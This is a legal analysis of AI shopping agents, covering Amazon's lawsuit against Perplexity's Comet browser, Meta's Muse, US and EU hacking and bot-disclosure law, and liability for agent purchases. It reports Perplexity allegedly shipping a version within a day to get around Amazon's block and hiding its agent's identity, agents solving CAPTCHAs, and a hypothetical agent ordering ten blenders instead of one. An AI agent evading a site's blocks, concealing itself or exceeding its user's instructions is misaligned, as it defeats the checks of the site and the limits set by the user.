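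Muse falls between the two. Like a human assistant, it uses one customer's account and buys at Amazon's own price. But Meta can run it for millions of people at once and could learn from their purchases, which no human assistant could do. Gruber expects Amazon to care more about a rival collecting purchasing data from its store than about the philosophy. Meta says it does not give its advertising systems people's conversations with Muse or the data on their virtual machines, but Amazon cannot check this itself.

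The concern about customer data is stronger than the one about quality. An order history can reveal illnesses, religion or a pregnancy, and a customer who asks an agent to buy a kettle may not expect it to read that history. The complaint that Muse ignores Amazon's personalisation is less convincing as a defence of customers, because some people will use an agent to avoid recommendations. Amazon could also warn customers about poorer results and let them decide whether to use an agent.

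Walmart's gateway shows that a shop can protect its customers' order histories without refusing the agent. If an operator offered Amazon the same arrangement, with an agent that identified itself and could not open past orders, Amazon would find it hard to justify a continued refusal on privacy grounds. It could still refuse for commercial reasons, to keep control over how people shop, since a shop is normally free to choose its partners.

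It is also unclear whose consent counts on a platform with many sellers. Hutchinson points out that the Amazon block keeps Muse away from the retailers who sell there as well as from Amazon's own products. Some of those retailers might welcome the extra orders. The opposite can happen on Shopify. Neely mentions that Google automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its checkout for agents. In both cases, a larger company made the initial decision for the sellers.

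## Is it unlawful computer access to use a customer's account through an undisclosed agent?

Using a customer's account through an undisclosed agent is probably not unlawful access under US federal law if the agent works through a browser on the customer's own computer and does what the customer asked. The Ninth Circuit took this view in Amazon v. Perplexity in August 2026, holding that the customer was probably the one who accessed Amazon's computers, even though Perplexity's servers computed how to navigate the store. Operators of hosted agents such as Muse have a weaker defence, because their own machines contact the shop.

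### What the shop has to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to cover government computers and computers that held national security or financial data. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer", which includes practically every web server. Violating the CFAA is a crime, and a company that loses money through a violation can also sue.

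Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, set out what a company has to show in such a lawsuit. The defendant must have:

1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. done so without authorisation, or gone beyond the authorisation it had;
3. obtained information by doing so;
4. obtained it from a protected computer; and
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

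Suppose a shop sues the operator of an agent that bought a kettle through a customer's account. The shop can easily show that its server is a protected computer and that the agent obtained information, since the agent read the shop's pages. It would have more trouble showing that the operator, rather than the customer, accessed the server, and that the customer's permission was not enough.

California has a similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) of 1987. Its wording is broader because it also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer "to be accessed". Amazon sued Perplexity under both laws.

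### The cases before agents

Amazon's best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it rewarded users who invited others to join, and with the users' consent it caused messages to go to their friends inside Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable. The lawyer Zefang Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) that the court decided Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. If the same rule applies to agents, a shop can end an operator's right to enter customers' accounts by sending the operator a letter.

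Van Buren v. United States, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, supports the opposite conclusion. A police sergeant looked up a licence plate in a police database for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who is allowed in does not violate the Act by entering for a forbidden reason. The Court worried that any other reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". On this logic, a customer with a valid password has authorised access even if the shop's terms ban agents.

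In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that the data company hiQ probably did not access LinkedIn without authorisation when it copied profiles that anyone could read without logging in, even though LinkedIn objected. The decision helps scrapers more than agents in customers' accounts, which are behind a password. The judges in the Perplexity case cited it mainly for its view that Congress wrote the CFAA to stop hacking.

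Perplexity relied most on Meta v. BrandTotal, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in California. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that recorded the data Facebook sent to users during normal browsing and passed it on to BrandTotal. The judge held that BrandTotal had read data on its users' computers and had not accessed Meta's. Comet's screenshots reach Perplexity in much the same way. But Comet's Assistant also opens pages and presses buttons, which BrandTotal's extension did not do.

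### From the first warning to the injunction

According to Smith, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, before Comet's public release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity released Comet in 2025 anyway. In Amazon's account, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then explained that agents had to act transparently in its store, and a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity's own marketing described it that way.

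On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier that kept Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon says Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon told Srinivas on 12 and 29 September that Comet had no permission.

On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba sent Srinivas a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). It first complains that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" in the store, then demands that Perplexity stop using Comet's agents, or any other means, to enter Amazon's websites covertly. The letter also had a legal purpose, because Power Ventures had lost its case over what it did after receiving a similar letter.

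Amazon sued on 4 November. In a blog post the same day, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, Perplexity called Amazon's demand "a threat to all internet users", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Perplexity also stressed that login details stay on the user's device. The court later decided the appeal based on where Comet's parts were located.

According to Smith, the dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to use a user-agent string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The two companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first successful block.

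Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. A preliminary injunction lasts while a case is pending, and the company asking for it has to show that it will probably win. Judge Chesney had described the case as a close call at the hearing. Her short written order found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and relied on Power Ventures to conclude that the user's permission was not enough. An article on the legal site Mondaq noted that no court had applied that case to AI agents before.

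Judge Chesney counted as loss the many hours that Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's store and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge paused the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask a higher court for a longer delay.

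### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction, first briefly and then until it could decide the appeal, so Comet could keep shopping at Amazon. Perplexity had already settled on its main argument, that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In its April brief, Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser. It argued that Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout, yet nobody thinks Apple has therefore accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity added that the Assistant has no intentions beyond the user's instructions. It also accused Amazon of using the ban to hold back AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

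Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws. It argued that Safari only displays pages and fills in boxes, while the Assistant decides for itself where to go next. Perplexity itself said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon said the actions belong to Perplexity because the decisions come from Perplexity's servers, just as the messages on Facebook belonged to Power even though users had approved them. Perplexity replied in May that building a browser and automatically answering its users' prompts did not amount to intentional access, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026).

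Like EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief for Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers also took part, which suggests that their industries expected the ruling to affect them.

At the hearing in Seattle on 11 June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. This analogy favours Amazon, but Tung added that much of the case depended on choosing the right one, and he later joined the ruling for Perplexity.

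### Why the judges decided that the customer made the access

The three judges lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith's opinion reaches its result in four steps:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. In federal law that word covers people and companies. The Assistant is neither, so it is a tool and cannot itself break the law.
2. The court therefore has to ask whether Perplexity used this tool to access Amazon's computers.
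3. To access a computer means to enter it, a definition the judges took from Van Buren. The browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers do not. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send back instructions, but that alone is not entry.
4. The customer is the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

For the third step, the judges quoted EFF's technical description at length and called it the clearest account of how the system works. Smith noted that both companies described the system the same way.

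The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Because the same words in the CFAA apply in criminal and civil cases, the rule also protects a company in a lawsuit. The judges doubted that Congress had wanted to make criminals of Amazon's customers. Under Amazon's reading, a customer who told the Assistant to buy a kettle could be guilty of helping Perplexity gain unlawful access.

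The judges rejected the California claim for the same reason. Amazon argued that California defines access more broadly. The judges accepted that it might, but said the claim still depended on who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the customer.

A court also has to weigh the harm to each side before it grants a preliminary injunction, and Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Its witnesses said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which could damage the store's reputation. The judges thought this too abstract, partly because customers who chose to use the Assistant might blame it rather than Amazon. Amazon also warned of security risks, but according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. An injunction would have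 stopped Perplexity from fully operating a product it had spent large sums on, and would have limited customers' choice.

### What the ruling does not cover

The judges repeatedly described their decision as narrow. They said they were not creating new rules for agents and had considered only access under the two hacking laws, on the facts in the court record. Perplexity might still be liable under other kinds of law for what the Assistant does. The judges also wrote that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms with customers.

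The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction, so the judges assessed the probable outcome without deciding the case. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the judges saw how to divide responsibility for AI agents as a new problem, because earlier cases involved simpler technology. New evidence about how Comet works could change the result.

Disclosure played almost no part in the judges' reasoning, even though it had started the dispute. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers, that remains true when the Assistant conceals itself. An agent that identified itself in every request would be in the same position under this ruling, except that Amazon could block it. Concealment might matter more under another part of the CFAA, which covers access with intent to defraud. Amazon included such a claim in its complaint, but Judge Chesney's order did not address it and Amazon did not raise it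 on appeal. That claim would also have required Amazon to show that Perplexity accessed its computers.

### How convincing is the reasoning?

The judges had good reason to treat the Assistant as a tool, but this does little to help Perplexity. A company counts as "whoever" under the statute, and it can still access a computer unlawfully by using a tool. The result therefore depends on whether the Assistant was Perplexity's tool or the user's, which the judges discussed less.

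The judges put a lot of weight on which computer contacts Amazon, but that cannot be the right test in every case. Suppose a criminal infects a stranger's laptop and uses it to break into a bank. The laptop sends screenshots to the criminal and receives instructions, while the criminal's own computer never contacts the bank. A court would hardly conclude that the laptop's owner broke in. This arrangement is technically very similar to Comet's, except that Comet's user asked for the task to be done and the laptop's owner did not. So the argument must depend heavily on the customer's instruction, even though the judges spent more time on the servers.

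They seem to have been aware of the problem, since they wrote that screenshots and instructions are not access "by themselves" and left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that did amount to entry. But they did not say how much control would be too much. A customer who names a particular kettle leaves the agent little to decide, but if the customer asks it to restock the kitchen every month, Perplexity's model chooses the products, the pages to read and the time of the visit.

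Eric Goldman, a law professor, discusses this uncertainty in comments added to a post on Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Goldman thinks courts will have to examine exactly what an operator does for its users, and that the operator will become legally responsible at some point that nobody can yet identify. Goldman expects inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits. Kieran McCarthy, who wrote the post and had called the March decision a "shockingly poor effort", is more positive and thinks the appeals court replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

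The judges also had trouble distinguishing Power Ventures. They wrote that it differed from Amazon's case "in several respects", but the only difference they spelled out was that the 2016 court had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. They conceded that the earlier opinion implied such access. An operator that wants to rely on the new ruling will need a better explanation of why Power was responsible for its users' messages but Perplexity is not responsible for its users' orders. Perhaps it is that Power was running its own promotional campaign, while the Assistant was buying what the customer wanted.

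The part on California law is the least convincing. Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant which button to press, and the browser then sends a request to Amazon. In ordinary English, Perplexity has helped cause that request. The customer has caused it too, but the law does not limit the cause to one person. The judges replied that the law concerns the person responsible, but that does not explain why Perplexity cannot be one.

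The outcome also depends on the wording of each country's law. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function intending to gain unauthorised access to data on any computer, or to enable such access. An operator there would have a weaker defence in saying that its servers never contacted the shop. It would have to argue instead that the customer's consent made the access authorised, or that it did not know the access was unauthorised.

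### What if the browser runs in the operator's cloud?

The third step of the judges' reasoning fails for a hosted agent. Muse's browser runs in Meta's data centre, so Meta could not say, as Perplexity did, that none of its computers had contacted the shop.

| Point in the judges' reasoning | Comet's Assistant | A hosted agent such as Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a person? | No | No |
| Who asks for the errand? | The customer | The customer |
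| Which machine contacts the shop? | The customer's computer | A machine in the operator's cloud |
| Who makes the access? | Probably the customer | Undecided |

Meta would still have a good argument that each user's virtual machine works like a rented computer, and that the person who rents it is the one accessing the shop's site. Goldman mentions a copyright case, Cablevision, that would help. Cablevision offered its customers a video recorder as a service and stored the copies on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By the same logic, a customer who sends Muse to buy a kettle would be the one accessing the shop's site, wherever the browser runs.

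In response, a shop would cite Power Ventures and could also cite Ticketmaster v. RMG, a 2007 case that Goldman discusses. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, as Goldman understands the facts, passed their purchase requests through network addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds, even though it was the brokers who wanted the tickets. Routing requests through the operator's own network could therefore count against a hosted agent, especially if the operator does it to avoid a block.

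Wu objects to making the result depend on where the browser runs. Two customers could give their agents the same instruction, yet only one agent's operator would risk committing a federal crime. Many operators are moving agents from users' computers to the cloud, so the ruling may soon cover a shrinking share of agents. Wu proposes that courts ask whether the agent was acting for the customer and, if so, presume that the operator shares the customer's right of access. The operator would lose this protection if it used the session for its own purposes.

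For instance, an agent that opens three product pages to choose a kettle is plainly acting for the customer. If it also opens 500 unrelated pages so that its operator can build a price database, it is acting for the operator. This distinction is sensible and easy to explain, and it would treat local and hosted agents alike. It is harder to apply when an operator improves its model using pages the agent had to read anyway, and the shop cannot see what the customer asked for. Wu answers that the shop can examine the requests it received and obtain the rest of the evidence from the operator during the lawsuit, but the shop would have to sue before it knew whether it had a case.

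A claim against the operator of a hosted agent is therefore stronger than Amazon's claim against Perplexity, though far from certain to succeed. Amazon has not yet tested such a claim against Muse. Constantin describes the block on Muse as based on contract law rather than hacking law.

### Whose permission counts, and what counts as loss

The judges found that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not have to decide whether it had authorisation. Authorisation would be a central issue in a case about a hosted agent.

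Under Power Ventures, the operator would need the shop's permission and would lose it if the shop clearly refused. Amazon refused Perplexity several times and had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse. Under Van Buren, the operator would argue that a customer with a valid password may enter the account, and that a ban on agents restricts only how the customer does so. IAPP's *Amazon, Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* takes this position and says that Judge Chesney appears to have overlooked it. On this view, breaching a shop's terms is not hacking, even if the shop makes access conditional on them.

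Van Buren does not settle the question, however. The sergeant had his own login and right to use the database, while an operator has only the access the customer has passed on. The Supreme Court also left open whether a gate must be technical or can be a contract or policy. Amazon's barrier of August 2025 was technical, but Wu argues that it was not a gate in the relevant sense, because it blocked the customer's software while the customer's password still worked. A court could just as well conclude that Perplexity went around a barrier meant for it.

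Operators have a better precedent under California's computer-access law. In Oracle v. Rimini Street, a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers who had a licence to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that the downloads did not break that law, because the customers were entitled to the files. A shop's customer is likewise entitled to see their own orders, so an operator could argue that an agent that reads them has only used a prohibited method.

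What counts towards the $5,000 loss is also unsettled, because the judges expressly declined to discuss it. Judge Chesney had included the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools against Comet. If that is right, almost any large site can reach the threshold by building a tool to block the agent it objects to. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court said the CFAA's idea of loss concerns technological harm, such as damaged files, which an agent doesn't cause by ordering a kettle. But a company responding to a real break-in also spends most of its money on staff, so a court would find it hard to exclude such costs completely.

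### Could the customer be liable instead?

The judges wanted to spare customers from criminal liability, yet they held that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against customers.

A customer has a much better defence than an operator. The account is the customer's own, the password is valid, and Van Buren protects people who are allowed into a system but break a rule about how they enter it. The judges also thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using Comet on Amazon. The defence would be weaker for someone who sent an agent in through a relative's account after Amazon had closed their own.

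Amazon has shown little interest in pursuing its own customers. IAPP says Amazon suspended some customers' accounts at first and then reversed the decision. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had terminated any Assistant user's account. Both may be right, because a suspension can be temporary. Amazon has put far more effort into suing Perplexity, which makes sense because closing an account loses it a shopper without stopping the agent's other users.

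### Since the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reported. Its petition called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The opinion now binds federal trial courts in California and the other western states in the Ninth Circuit, though the refusal does not mean that the court's other judges agree with it. Courts elsewhere can decide differently. Under the usual 90-day limit, Amazon had until 9 December to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

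The lawsuit went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began to block Muse. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin reported. Amazon also relied more on contract law, which does not require proof that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers.

The accusation matters because the August ruling depends heavily on the facts in the record. The judges accepted that no Perplexity computer had contacted Amazon's. If evidence showed that Perplexity's servers had sent requests directly to the store, or had controlled the Assistant more closely than the judges understood, Amazon could argue that the ruling no longer fits the facts and ask for a new injunction. An error about a lesser technical detail would embarrass Perplexity but wouldn't change who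 accessed Amazon's computers. So far this is only Amazon's allegation, and proving it would take evidence from inside Perplexity's systems, which Amazon can demand as the lawsuit continues.

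## Does any law already require an agent to say that it is software?

No law now in force in the United States or the EU appears to require an agent to identify itself to a website. Several laws require software to identify itself to people, and these can apply when an agent writes to a seller or posts a review. They seldom apply when an agent fills in an order form, because usually only a server processes the form.

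Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle from a shop, message a marketplace seller offering $20 for a second-hand one, and post a review. The agent does all three in the customer's own accounts without saying that it is software. This may breach the sites' terms, but those are contracts rather than disclosure laws.

### California's bot law

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is unlawful to use a bot to communicate or interact with another person in California online if the person using it:

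1. intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity;
2. does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication; and
3. wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

California's bot law defines a bot in a way that excludes many agents. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the definition as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. An account that a customer has used by hand for ten years does not become a bot when an agent uses it once. The customer could also argue that an order they asked the agent to place comes from a person. An account that an agent opened and runs alone fits the definition better.

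Even then, an ordinary purchase would probably be lawful. The shop can count as the "other person", because the law's definition of a person includes legal entities, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But the agent does not deceive the shop about the order's content, since the customer wants one kettle and pays for it.

By the same reasoning, the law does not cover an honest message. If the customer will pay $20, an offer of $20 is true, even if the seller wrongly believes that a human typed it. If the agent invents a rival seller to bring the price down, the law could apply because the content is false and the purpose is a sale. A review that reports the customer's real opinion is also outside the law. A network of automated accounts praising a kettle that nobody has used is close to what the law was written to address.

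California's AB 410 would have removed much of this complexity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), bots would have had to disclose their identity before interacting with a person, answer truthfully when asked about their identity, and not pose as human. An agent might then have had to tell the seller that it was a bot even when its offer was honest. A committee held the bill on 29 August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025), and it did not become law.

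### Laws that protect the buyer

Other states have disclosure rules for businesses that use AI to talk to consumers. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the consumer clearly asks. In high-risk situations, some licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked. Maine's 2025 law bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they disclose that it is not.

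Both laws apply to the seller's side of a transaction, so neither covers a customer's agent. If a shop employee asks the agent whether it is a bot, the employee has no right to an answer under Utah's rule. But a trader whose agent answers buyers' questions on a marketplace would have to comply with both laws.

A U.S. Senate committee sent the GUARD Act to the full chamber on 11 May (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require AI chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures. It too covers what chatbots tell their users, not what agents tell websites.

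### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule is broader because it does not depend on intent to deceive. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name, which for an agent will usually be the operator. Customers who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no such duty.

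Article 50, including its duty to inform people, has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act delayed only a separate duty, to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. That delay ended on 2 December, so all of Article 50 now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

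The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) set four conditions for the article's duty to inform: there must be an AI system, a two-way exchange, direct contact, and a human on the other side. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, uses the same four. Agents that can interact with people while making bookings, handling correspondence or buying things meet these conditions and must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting".

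The second half of that sentence goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. An operator could therefore reasonably argue that it had complied if its agent said it was an AI but did not name its user.

When an agent places an ordinary order for a kettle, there is probably no duty to inform anyone that it is software. The Commission excludes background calls between AI systems when the output is not meant to reach a person. A shop's checkout may not be an AI system, but the reason for the exclusion still applies because no human is taking part in an exchange. This changes if the agent opens a live chat with the shop's staff to ask about delivery. When an operator cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with a person,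 the Commission expects the agent to say that it is software wherever such contact is reasonably likely, including contact with a company's employees.

The message to the seller is the clearest case. The agent must identify itself as AI by the first contact, and a line at the top of the message would normally be enough. A Web Bot Auth signature alone would not be enough, because the Commission does not accept machine-readable marks on their own if the person cannot see them. The marketplace's servers are unlikely to check for a line in the message, though, so the agent could meet the rule without identifying itself to the marketplace.

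An exception applies if the customer properly reviews the agent's text and sends it personally. Having the chance to review it is not enough. It is less clear whether the exception applies when an agent shows a draft and sends it after the customer taps "approve", since some customers will read the draft carefully and others will not read it at all.

Reviews are harder to classify. People usually read a review without answering it, so it is hardly a two-way exchange. But the Commission lists bots on social networks among its examples, and it counts AI content that prompts a human response. An agent that answers readers' questions under its review would almost certainly have to say that it is software, while one that posts a single review and does nothing more might not.

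The duty to mark content matters more here. If the agent wrote the review, its provider must ensure that the text carries a machine-readable mark, unless the software only did standard editing. The mark would not show the site who pressed "submit". A separate duty requires a visible label on AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A private customer would not need this label, but a company might if it used an agent to publish warnings about dangerous kettles and no human had reviewed the text, because the Commission gives consumer safety as an example of a matter of public interest.

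Operators outside the EU must also comply if they offer an agent there or if people in the EU use its output, though incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough by itself. Meta launched Muse only in the United States, so one American customer's message to a seller in Lyon would probably not bring Meta under the Act.

The table applies the laws in force to the three errands.

| Duty | Buying a kettle | Messaging a seller | Posting a review |
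|---|---|---|---|
| California: disclose the bot | No, if the order is genuine | Only for a largely automated account that deceives to win a sale | Only for a largely automated account that deceives to win a sale |
| Utah and Maine: tell consumers about AI | No | Only if the user is a business writing to a consumer | Generally no |
| EU: inform people | Probably not, if no person takes part | Yes, unless the customer reviews and sends it | Unclear, but yes if the agent replies to readers |
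| EU: mark generated text | No, for an ordinary order form | Yes, if the agent wrote it | Yes, if the agent wrote it |

### Ticket bots

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) regulates automated buying of event tickets but does not require software to identify itself. It prohibits bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep the buying order fair. It also prohibits anyone who took part in the evasion, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

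An agent that buys two tickets for its user, within the limit, does not violate the Act merely by looking like a customer. Using 20 accounts to buy 50 tickets probably does violate it, even if the agent identifies itself. A single purchase could also be a violation if the site uses a CAPTCHA to keep the queue fair and the agent solves it, as some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested could do. It is uncertain whether solving the CAPTCHA counts as getting around a control when a real customer wants the ticket.

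Britain made it an offence in 2018 to use software to exceed ticket purchase limits for financial gain. EU consumer law bans traders from reselling tickets to consumers if the traders bought them by using automated means to get around such limits. Both laws prohibit evading the seller's rules, so an honest user-agent string would be no defence. Enforcement has been slow in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the BOTS Act in 2021.

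### Bills that would make agents identify themselves to websites

The known proposals for a general duty of disclosure to websites come from the United States. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, write that lawmakers who want to regulate web crawlers have recently focused on transparency. Some of the lawmakers' bills define a crawler so broadly that they would also cover an agent working for one customer.

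New York's bill has advanced the furthest. The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) would require any crawler that visits a news site to send an accurate user-agent string giving the product's name and version and the company behind it. The crawler would also have to disclose every purpose the content could be used for. The definition of a crawler includes the term "AI agent", and the bill has no exception for logged-in users. An agent that opens an article in a subscriber's account would therefore have to identify itself to the newspaper, but an agent that visits a shop's site would not have to identify itself to the shop.

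An operator would violate the New York bill only if its undisclosed crawler damaged or burdened the site or caused economic harm. One subscriber's agent is unlikely to strain a server, but a publisher might count lost advertising as economic harm. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day.

New York's legislature passed the measure in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's headline, *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*, was a little premature, since the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. In August, EFF and other civil society groups urged her to reject it because it "harms free expression" (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*). By early December there was no sign that she had signed or vetoed it.

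A federal bill would apply to websites of every kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), in the text that its sponsor Laurel Lee published in July, defines a stealth bot as one that accesses a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. It contains two prohibitions:

- Nobody may use a stealth bot in a way that is likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation.
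- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

This bill would treat the kettle order, the message and the review alike, because the agent accesses a website each time. Amazon could argue that an agent that skips its sponsored products burdens its commercial operation. The second prohibition does not require such harm. It might apply to Comet if Perplexity sends Chrome's user-agent string to hide the Assistant, but Perplexity could answer that the string keeps pages working and that a human does use the browser. Each violation could cost up to $53,000.

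This bill and New York's are also loosely drafted, since both define their terms to include any "client" or "user agent". Read literally, those words cover an ordinary browser, which does not send sites information about what its user intends to do with a page. The conditions about harm and disguise would exempt most people, but a court would have to decide how far the definitions reach.

Senator Mark Warner's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give agents access to platforms in return for identification. It would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Users could appoint an agent to manage their account, and the platform would have to provide an interface for it on fair terms. The agent's operator would first have to register with the FTC, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered operators. Someone running an agent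 for themselves would have to register too.

Under the draft, Amazon could not refuse Muse merely because Meta is a competitor. It could set security standards, but it would have to report any refusal based on them to the FTC, and Meta could appeal. Meta could not use customers' data for advertising. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) also wants agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, which goes beyond naming the software. The draft would encourage disclosure mainly by rewarding it, since it does not expressly ban an agent from using the ordinary website without registering.

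Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says the introduced version likewise requires platforms to admit authorised agents. Lee introduced the House bill two days later, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

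## Who is liable for what an agent does under a user's name?

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy one blender for under $50, and the agent orders ten at $45 each from the customer's logged-in account. The shop charges $450 to the card on file and ships all ten. In the United States, the order probably binds the customer, who would then have to return nine blenders, dispute the payment or claim the extra $405 from the agent's operator. No court appears to have decided such a case. If the agent hid from the shop that it was an agent, the shop may also have claims, but it would struggle to show that this caused it any loss.

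### Is there a contract for ten blenders?

Almost every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published in 1999. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. Under the official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had software with fixed instructions in mind, but they foresaw programs that learn from experience and left courts free to adapt the definition.

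The customer cannot escape the order merely because nobody looked at it. Under UETA's rule on automated transactions, which Arizona enacted as *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Here, the two are the customer's AI agent and the shop's checkout program. The federal E-SIGN Act, as published by Justia, also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute settles whether a mistake like this one is attributable to the customer, which depends mostly on the law of agency.

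Agency law binds a person (the principal) to what they told an agent to do (actual authority) and to what they led the other side to reasonably believe the agent was allowed to do (apparent authority). Software is not a legal person, so these rules apply to it only by analogy. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* expects courts to attribute an agent's purchase to the person it acts for, but warns that retailers may struggle to prove what the agent was authorized to do.

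The agent had no actual authority to buy ten blenders. Apparent authority is also hard to apply, because a shop that doesn't know about the agent thinks the customer placed the order and has no belief about what an agent may do. The shop would argue more simply that contract law goes by what people appear to agree to, and that the customer gave the agent the means to place orders in their name. A court would probably accept this argument for ten blenders but might not for a thousand, because a buyer can sometimes get out of an order that the seller should have noticed was a mistake.

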